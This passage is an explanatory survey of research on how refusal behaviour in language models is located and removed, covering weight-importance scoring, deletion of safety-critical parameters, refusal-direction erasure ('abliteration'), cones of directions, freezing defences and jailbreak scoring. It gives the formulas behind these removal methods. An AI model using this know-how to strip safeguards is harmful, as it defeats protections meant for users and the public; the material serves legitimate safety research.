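# How Attribution Methods Expose the Safety Behaviours of Language Models to Removal

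## How refusals are trained and how behaviour is traced to parts of a model

Before releasing a large language model, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or with making a weapon. Attribution means tracing a behaviour like this to the parts of the model that produce it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used attribution to explain why unusual prompts can bypass refusals and why further training, even on harmless data, can weaken them. But anyone who knows which parts of a model make it refuse also knows which parts to remove, and anyone with a copy of the model can try removing them.

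### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

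stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP then combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

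Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original vector plus everything the components have added so far. In the basic form of ablation, a researcher removes one contribution from this sum and lets the rest of the model run. This changes more than the one contribution, because every later component reads the altered stream and computes something different from it.

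A model's weights are the billions of values learned in training, which stay fixed while the model runs and determine what each head and MLP computes. Its activations are the temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. Edited weights can be saved and reused, but an edit to the activations has to be repeated each time the model runs.

The word "neuron" has several meanings. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can mean a single dimension of any activation, and uses it for the units in the middle of an MLP. Wei and colleagues use it for a single entry in a weight matrix, so "3% of neurons" in their paper means 3% of individual weights. In any of these senses, single units are often hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that one MLP neuron commonly responds to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Many researchers therefore look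 for directions instead, which are fixed combinations of many numbers in the stream whose strength can be measured for any given text.

### What refusal training changes

A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It learns to refuse mostly in later stages. The simplest of these is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers add harmful requests paired with polite refusals to a larger pool of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with roughly 5% refusal examples is enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

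A later stage often uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and change), describes the two kinds of pair a developer needs. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. For a harmless prompt, the rejected answer is a needless refusal. The pairs train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits any safe help the model can still offer.

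These objectives do not reward the model for forgetting. The training loss falls when the model outputs a refusal, whether or not it could still write out the dangerous answer. One would therefore expect training to change how the model uses its knowledge but leave much of that knowledge intact.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found roughly that pattern when they compared models before and after these later stages. They gave a model a false statement, replaced one of the model's internal states with the matching state from a true statement, and checked whether the verdict moved from "false" towards "true". If it did, that state carried the fact. The resulting maps for the original and the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, but the direction associated with refusal differed between the two models.

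That experiment used statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, along with facts from a training set, so applying its result to hazardous knowledge is an extrapolation. Cruder support for it comes from several studies cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples suppressed refusals. A few examples cannot teach a model a body of chemistry, so detailed answers after such fine-tuning must draw on knowledge from earlier training.

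Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three models and found that training on written-out safety reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The parts responsible for refusal in one model may therefore differ from those in another model, or in the same model trained differently.

### Prediction, causation and localisation

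Attribution studies make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an observer can predict from a part of the model how the model is likely to behave. A stronger claim is that removing the part changes the behaviour. The strongest is that the behaviour is located only in that part.

A car illustrates the difference between predicting a behaviour, stopping it and locating it. A driver can predict from the fuel gauge when the car will stop, but unplugging the gauge does not stop the car. Cutting the fuel line does, but this does not show that the car's motion resides in the fuel line, because cutting the ignition cable also stops the car.

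The usual tool for prediction is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Wei and colleagues trained one on each of the 1,024 attention heads in a Llama-2 chat model. For more than half of the heads, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most predictive heads weakened refusals less than removing individual weights chosen by other methods, for the same loss of general ability. Probably harmfulness is just easy to detect, and many heads carry some information about it without determining whether the model refuses.

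In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. They fitted harmfulness probes to eight chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 versions of those models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. In 84 of the 138, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Yet at the last token of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as before, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. This held even for a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

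The readout did change at the last token before the answer begins. Where refusals had weakened, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% where they had held. This suggests where the problem lies, but it is only a correlation. Cao and colleagues note that a probe can show what information a model's states contain, but not whether the model uses it.

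To show that a model uses a part, researchers have to intervene on it, and the results can mislead in two ways. If they remove the part and nothing changes, the model may still have been using it, because transformers hold much of their information redundantly and other parts can compensate for its loss. If the behaviour does change, the removal may have disturbed something else. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example of the limit, noting that a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only structure that does so, and may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. To show that a behaviour depends on only one set of parts, a researcher would have to rule out every other combination, which removing a single set cannot do.

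This limit affects defenders more than attackers. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals needs only the causal claim, because one effective removal is enough. A developer who wants to protect refusals by guarding the located parts needs something close to the strongest claim, because an attacker can use any unguarded route just as well.

### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. On its own, it is nearly useless for judging an ablation, because a broken model that outputs random characters also stops refusing.

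When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for safe answers, regardless of what else those weights did, the refusals disappeared, but average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. The tests are multiple-choice, mostly with two or four options, and blind guessing would score about 0.37, so the edited model did no better than chance. When Hossain and colleagues tuned attacks for harmfulness alone, the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 59% to 18% on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro. They therefore count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score.

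The experimenter chooses where to set such limits. Wei and colleagues treat an average accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable utility, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 loses roughly 40% of what the model had gained over chance. Multiple-choice tests also give little evidence of whether a model can still write a long, coherent answer. A single test is still a fair first check. In the tampering experiments of Hossain and colleagues, when MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

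Attack success has a worse problem, which is deciding what counts as an answer. The cheapest method searches each response for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and records a success when it finds none. Wei and colleagues scored their models this way. So did 14 of the 76 papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed. The alternative is to have a person, a trained classifier or another language model judge whether the response is actually harmful and useful. StrongREJECT, a widely used scheme of this kind, works out its score as

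score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague and unconvincing non-refusal.

The two approaches can disagree almost completely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested translated harmful requests on three models. Phrase counting gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions gave 2.7%. They read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The study also shows that allowing more attempts inflates the rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts with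 no change in the model.

Newer training methods will probably make phrase counting even less reliable. A model trained to give safe partial help may never apologise, so a search for apologies would count its harmless answers as successful attacks.

Judges also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on identical responses, including 1,040 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. Phrase matching caught 41 of the 48 real successes but also counted 27 failures as successes. Two of the more sophisticated judges gave opposite results on which of two models was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference between the models. One judge missed most of the fake news that the second model wrote, and the other flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels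 and found that those that break the decision into parts did better than those that make one overall judgement. The best judge matched the human labels on 92.3% of responses in the larger dataset, but the same team built both the judge and the dataset.

Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean very little, but large effects are more reliable. All eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators rated removal of the refusal direction (a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ) above an attack that only altered the prompt, by 58 to 91 points depending on the evaluator and the model.

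### Who can use the methods

Tracing refusal inside a model requires reading its activations or weights, and removing it this way requires changing them, so both require a copy of the model. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use tools, the internal analyses needed open weights, while the behavioural tests also ran on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The methods therefore apply to open-weight models, and to closed models if someone steals the weights. A person who can only send prompts to a closed model may still find a prompt that gets past its refusals, but cannot locate or delete anything inside the model.

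Customers of fine-tuning services have an intermediate level of access. They supply training data, which can sometimes weaken refusals, and Hossain and colleagues cite work on data crafted to evade the company's checks. But the company does the training on its own machines, so customers cannot inspect activations or set a chosen weight to zero. The company can also screen its models' inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave such filters off, so the only safeguards certain to come with the file are those in the weights.

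## Experiments that score individual weights

Most later searches for the weights behind refusals build on the study by Wei and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know whether a small set of weights contributes to refusals and to little else, which would help explain why refusals are so fragile. They studied two chat models from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The weights were public, and Meta had trained the models extensively for safety. Meta had also released versions without that training, which is part of the researchers' case for publishing.

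The method comes from pruning, which means deleting weights from a network to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Engineers want to delete the weights that matter least, so they give each weight an importance score, an estimate of how much the model's behaviour would change if that weight were zero. Wei and colleagues computed these scores on one set of harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals and another set of ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. A high score on the first set suggests that a weight matters for refusing, and a high score on the second suggests that it matters for general ability, or utility.

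### Estimating what a deletion would do

The direct way to learn what a weight does is to set it to zero and run the model again, but nobody can do this separately for seven billion weights. The SNIP score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019 for pruning, estimates the result of each deletion without carrying it out. It starts from the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a refusal:

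*L* = −log *p*(refusal | harmful request)

The less likely the refusal, the higher the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight *w*, written ∂*L*/∂*w*, is the slope: how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Training software computes this slope for every weight at once. The score is then

SNIP score of *w* = | *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w* |

Multiplying a weight by the slope of the loss approximates the size of the effect of deleting it. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes it by −*w*, and over a short distance the loss changes by about the distance times the slope. If a weight is 0.5 and its slope is −0.2, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 (−0.5 × −0.2), which makes the refusal roughly 10% less likely. Wei and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these products over many examples, so that a weight with opposite effects on two requests still counts as important.

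The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as a weight is reduced to zero, which is more plausible for small weights than for large ones. It also treats each weight as if it were deleted alone, but the experiments removed more than 100 million at a time, and weights that seem harmless to delete individually may matter a lot together. Because the formula drops the sign, a weight that works against refusing can score as high as one that supports it. The score is therefore only a way to choose candidates, and the evidence comes from removing them and testing the model.

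The Wanda score, which also comes from pruning, needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the signal that the weight receives while the model writes its response. If either is close to zero, the weight contributes little. Wanda therefore measures how much deleting the weight would change the output of its layer, whereas SNIP estimates the effect on the final answer.

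Wei and colleagues also used a low-rank analysis, which examines directions instead of single weights. Each weight matrix in the 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 independent output directions, which the paper calls ranks. They recorded each matrix's output during refusals and found the directions that accounted for most of it, then did the same for ordinary answers. Finally, they removed the part of each matrix that produces output along the refusal directions, except where those coincided with the directions found for ordinary answers.

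### Subtracting the weights that ordinary tasks need

A weight can score highly for safety without being specific to it. Refusing a request for help with fraud, for example, requires language comprehension and grammatical writing, and the weights involved also serve harmless requests. To exclude such shared weights, Wei and colleagues took a set difference, keeping only the top-scoring weights for safety that did not also rank near the top for utility.

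Invented scores for four weights show how this works.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | Top two for safety? | Top two for utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | yes | yes |
| B | 7 | 1 | yes | no |
| C | 1 | 6 | no | yes |
| D | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The top two weights for safety are A and B, and the top two for utility are A and C. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves only B. Weight A has the highest safety score but stays in the model, because deleting it would probably damage everything else the model does. The subtraction therefore finds weights that contribute to refusals and that the model can otherwise do without, rather than those that contribute most to refusals. Researchers call the weights it finds safety-critical parameters.

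### The effect of removing the weights

With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate close to 1, while average accuracy stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, Wei and colleagues removed 2.41% of that model's weights. It then failed to refuse 92 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and its accuracy was 0.51. Without the subtraction, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

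Probe scores isolated safety less well. Even the least informative attention head in the 7-billion-parameter model let a probe sort harmful from harmless requests with 78% accuracy, so the scores hardly distinguish one head from another.

When the researchers removed under 1% of the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model still refused most plain harmful requests, with attack success between 0.06 and 0.21 in the reported cases. Attack success rose to at least 0.94 when they added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make a model comply. The removal did not cause all of this success, because the suffixes sometimes worked on the intact model too. The effect of removal is clearer in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the same suffixes never worked on the intact model but worked 82–92% of the time after removals of under 1%, with accuracy at about 0.60. A model can therefore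 lose much of its resistance to attack and still appear safe on a test that only asks harmful questions directly.

The edits based on the low-rank analysis preserved the models best. One edit to the smaller model raised attack success on plain requests to 0.71 and left accuracy unchanged at 0.58. Raising attack success without losing accuracy was harder in the larger model. Edits that kept its accuracy at 0.60 or above raised attack success on plain requests to at most 0.41, and the one that raised it to 0.91 reduced accuracy to 0.52. All of these edits changed fewer than 2.5% of the ranks.

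Wei and colleagues then did the reverse and removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Randomly deleting a tenth of the weights had pushed accuracy below 0.5, but these deletions left it largely stable, and the smaller model became slightly harder to attack. They take this as a sign that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety. This interpretation is doubtful because a low score means only that deleting a weight should make little difference in either direction. The improvement was also inconsistent, since removing the weights that Wanda ranked lowest made the larger model easier to attack. In addition, the researchers had prepared the fixed suffixes in advance, so these may have stopped working simply because the model had changed.

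### Results on newer models

The main result comes from one family of models from 2023 and was measured by counting phrases. Accuracy also fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reports nearly the same result on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Removing 2.95% of the weights gave 91% attack success, again measured by counting phrases, and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 47.1% on a different set of tests. This repeat makes a coding error or a lucky run less likely, but it used the same model and the same kind of scoring, so it doesn't resolve the other doubts.

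Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested other models in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, adding random noise to weights instead of deleting them. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Adding noise to the 1% of weights with the highest SNIP scores raised attack success on Llama 3 8B from 15.3% to 37.6%. Adding it to a random 1% raised the rate only to 15.6%, so the score had picked out weights that matter. On Qwen3-30B, which uses only some of its weights for each token, the rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8%, compared with 3.5% for random weights.

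These increases are far smaller than the jump to 0.92 on Llama 2, but the two experiments differ too much to show that newer models are sturdier. Noise leaves part of a weight's contribution in place. Qi and colleagues also ranked weights by safety score alone, without subtracting those that matter for utility, and a judge that reads the answer is a stricter test than a search for apologies. The direction of the effect and its specificity hold in both experiments.

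Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to a replication, although two of them also worked on the original study. They used a variant of the SNIP score and the same subtraction on Llama 3.1 8B and on two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and they scored the answers with StrongREJECT instead of counting phrases. Deleting weights removed refusals in these models too. The original procedure had similar effects on behaviour but did somewhat more damage to general ability, and it deleted about 2,600 times as many weights. The figure of 3% is therefore the size of one set of weights that works, not a measure of how much of a model refusal occupies, because a far smaller set can also work.

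Their main experiment looked instead for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once something has got past its refusals. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful content under several strong attacks. Across five further kinds of attack, the reduction ranged from 32% to over 99%, depending on the attack and the model. Removing random weights of matching number and size did not have this effect. When the researchers also removed the refusal weights, so that the model could no longer decline, it often produced incoherent text in reply to harmful requests.

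Models without the harmful-answer weights could still refuse, and models without the refusal weights could still write harmful answers. This fits the view that refusal training leaves the ability to answer mostly in place. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back, so deleting the harmful-answer weights had not erased the underlying knowledge. The deletion also made the models refuse too often, including on harmless questions about personal finance.

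Orgad and colleagues found that this separation was weak in models that had only been pretrained and stronger in those with safety training. When refusals did not contribute to the separation, it appeared in checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B only from the stage where the model was trained on preferred and rejected answers. Under the same condition, it did not appear in Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Safety training may therefore create some of the structure that makes these behaviours removable, though the models also differ in other ways.

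### Whether the scores keep finding the same weights

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, different sets of harmful requests should identify the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* on the two Llama 2 models and on models from the Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They assembled ten sets of harmful requests and found the top-scoring weights with each. They then divided the number of weights found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one, so perfect agreement would give 1. The result was between 0.28 and 0.46 for SNIP and between 0.55 and 0.72 for Wanda, depending on the model and the number of weights selected.

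Subtracting the weights important for utility lowered agreement to 0.15–0.26 for SNIP and 0.25–0.37 for Wanda. The drop matters because the remaining lists are supposed to hold the weights specific to safety. When each set of requests covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, sets with more similar content also led to more similar weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77.

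Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. Their measure is strict, since a weight missing from just one of ten lists counts as a disagreement. Ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would share almost no weights, so an overlap of 0.15 still points to a shared core. Li and colleagues did not establish whether deleting that core alone would remove refusals. A lack of overlap also does not show that the lists are wrong, because deleting any one of several different sets of weights can be enough to stop a behaviour.

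Orgad and colleagues report that, on Llama 3.1 8B, their small set of refusal weights has an overlap of only 0.02% with the much larger set that the original procedure selects. If this is the number of shared weights divided by the total number of distinct weights in the two sets, the kind of measure they use for other comparisons, a set 2,600 times smaller than the other could not score above about 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of it. The difference in size is therefore better evidence that the sets differ than the overlap is. The researchers also state that their experiments with harmful answers show that the chosen weights are necessary for the behaviour, not that they are sufficient. Deleting those weights impairs the behaviour, but a model with only those weights does not work at all.

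*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) raises a related challenge to the low-rank result. The researchers compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training to find the directions along which training had changed each matrix most. Further training on harmful data interacted with these directions in much the same way as further training on mathematics, which would not be expected if the directions were specific to safety. When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along these directions, updates from mathematics training improved mathematics more than they did along random directions, and updates from harmful data made the model more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

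In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into mathematical training data, then removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, so removing the directions gave no special protection. This does not refute the results of the low-rank edits on Llama 2. Wei and colleagues derived their directions from the model's outputs while it refused, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues derived theirs from changes in the weights. The two studies also addressed different questions, since an edit can break refusals with little loss of accuracy even if no set of directions contains everything about safety and nothing else.

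### Freezing the located weights

An obvious use of a list of safety-critical weights is to protect those weights. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions and answers while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores, so training could not change them. The table gives the attack success rate on plain requests after this fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
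|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped against the lightest fine-tuning, but with 100 harmless examples, freezing nearly half the model made no difference, and freezing two-thirds of it lowered the rate by only five points. Both frozen shares were many times larger than the 3% whose removal had been enough to break refusals.

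Part of the reason is that freezing a weight preserves its value but not its effect. A weight multiplies the signal it receives, so if training changes earlier parts of the network, the frozen weight will affect the answer differently. Later parts of the network can also learn to override its effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new routes around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a route, but their result is hard to explain if refusal depends only on the values of the highest-scoring weights. The instability that Li and colleagues measured also makes it harder to choose which weights to freeze, because a developer who locates them with one collection of requests will miss many that another collection would have identified.

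Other researchers have had more success with freezing. Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it preserved refusals, contrary to the Llama 2 result. Qi and colleagues froze 90% of the weights and trained only the 10% least relevant to safety, according to a score they devised. They tested this on three Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, using news classification, medical questions and school mathematics. Attack success rose by at most 2 points, compared with 9 to 18 points when they trained a random 10%, and the models learned the new tasks about equally well in both cases.

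The two results may be compatible. Qi and colleagues froze more of the model and trained it on narrow tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues used general instructions, which may push a model harder to comply with any request. The studies also used different models, scores and ways of judging answers, so it is not yet clear which difference matters most. Both suggest that freezing can slow the accidental loss of refusals if the training is mild enough or enough of the model is frozen.

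Neither experiment tested the case where someone wants to remove the refusals. The person running the training chooses whether to freeze the weights, and nothing in the model's file enforces it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could freeze the weights, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train every weight or use the same scores to choose which ones to delete.

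## Experiments that compare activations

Researchers can compare the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce, instead of scoring weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found a single refusal direction whose removal stopped most refusals. Much of the later work disputes that refusal depends on only one direction.

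The team first looked for the attention heads and neurons behind refusal. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that first described the result, they found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. They then guessed that many kinds of harmful request produce one shared signal and that the model refuses when this signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and adding it should cause them.

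### Finding a direction and erasing it

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This difference in means is a vector that points from the average harmless activation towards the average harmful one.

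Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. If harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference in means is (2, 0). The two sets differ only along the first axis, so the refusal direction is (1, 0) once scaled to length 1. To erase a direction from an activation *x*, the researchers calculate how far *x* extends along it and subtract that part:

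erased *x* = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

Here *r* is the direction with length 1, and the projection *x* · *r* is the extent of *x* along *r*. For an activation of (2.5, 0.8) the projection is 2.5, so erasing the direction leaves (0, 0.8). The second number and any information it carries are unchanged. In a real model the direction is spread over thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding the direction, scaled to length 2, to a harmless activation of (0.9, 1.2) gives (2.9, 1.2), which looks like a harmful one.

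Erasing the direction sets every request's value on the first axis to 0. Harmless requests average 1 on that axis in this example, so the erasure changes them too, and it does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. Researchers therefore need to measure whether ordinary behaviour survives.

Each layer of a model gives its own difference in means. Arditi and colleagues used a separate set of requests to choose among these candidates, looking for one that stopped refusals when erased, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's output little. They therefore chose the direction because it worked, and they describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a study of how best to find such a direction. They found one in all 13 models.

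### The two causal tests

In the main tests, the researchers erased the direction at every layer and token while the models responded to 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of these requests. With the direction erased, they stopped refusing most of them and often gave unsafe answers.

For the opposite test, the researchers added the difference in means while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused and said the information could be dangerous.

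Arditi and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests both by counting phrases and with a classifier, and the two methods sometimes disagreed. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that it is round. Another, asked how to build a bomb, described something close to a bath bomb. Both answers were successful attacks according to the phrase count but not the classifier.

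Erasing the direction worked better than Wei and colleagues' approach of removing the attention heads that best predict harmfulness, probably because erasure removes the signal at every layer, whichever component produced it.

The researchers also show mathematically that a permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction each time the model runs. Practitioners call this edit abliteration, and models modified this way now circulate widely.

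### Refusals that survive the edit

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Adding it made models refuse in the yoga example and others like it, which supports the claim that it is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is harder to defend because of the paper's own results on HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests.

HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The researchers ran 159 requests with and without that prompt, and a trained classifier judged the answers. The unedited models answered fewer than 10% of these requests. The table shows the share that the edited models answered.

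| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is minimal, so the researchers first suspected that the wording explained the difference between the models. But using the Llama 2 prompt with the edited Qwen models did not change the results significantly. They then tried 12 varied prompts on the two edited 7-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts of any kind.

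Anyone running a downloaded model can delete the system prompt, but its effect is relevant to how refusal works. The edit stops every component from writing to the refusal direction, so the prompt must have made the edited Llama 2 7B withhold harmful answers by some other means. Some of the failed attacks may have produced poor or evasive answers, since HarmBench counts only harmful ones as successes. Still, the prompt lowered the attack success rate by 57 points, which strongly suggests that the model has another way to decline.

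### Effects on other abilities

The edit damaged general ability much less than deleting individual weights did in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues report results on three broad tests for the largest model in each family: MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All 15 scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original, some higher and some lower.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of these models. The researchers point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. A model that no longer declines such questions may repeat the misconception instead.

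Part of the loss seems to come from how researchers estimate the direction. A difference in means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests on average, including topic and phrasing, whether or not it affects refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and optimised it until erasing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them, with a penalty for changing the model's responses to harmless requests. On seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, erasing the difference in means lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Erasing the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points, about 40% less on average.

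### Cones of directions

In a forum post, Arditi's team presented a plot as further evidence that refusal has only one dimension. Harmful and harmless requests separated only along the axis on which the activations varied most. But a direction along which the two sets of requests differ only slightly could still affect refusals.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions that work. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions built from a few perpendicular ones:

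direction = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with every λ at or above zero

If two perpendicular directions are "up" and "right", the cone contains every direction from up to right. It leaves out directions that point down or left, because adding those could work against refusal. The researchers adjusted the *b* vectors until the directions between them also controlled refusal. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of erasing each one.

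Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, a tiny part of a space with thousands. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions got worse, and in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model performance dropped markedly beyond four. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models have longer activation vectors, with 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

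A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Erasing one direction in a model may also affect a perpendicular one, because it alters what later layers compute. This differs from the example with two numbers, where erasing the first axis left the second untouched. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased an optimised direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference in means also became weaker in later layers. The two directions might therefore act through the same mechanism.

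To address this, they introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They found several directions that came close to this and still affected refusals more than random directions did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In the small Gemma 2 model, erasing several of them together weakened refusals more than erasing one. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

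It is less clear whether models use these directions in ordinary operation. A search through thousands of dimensions for anything that stops refusals may find weak points that play no part in normal refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this by showing that a prompt can affect one of the independent directions. They optimised suffixes to suppress it, and these got past refusals 36% of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. But the suffixes themselves came from a search for text that suppresses the direction. The researchers also used the original refusal direction to generate the example answers for every search, and they acknowledge that sharing these examples may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

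The extra directions leave Arditi and colleagues' causal result standing, but they undermine the idea that refusal resides in the difference in means alone.

### Refusals for different reasons

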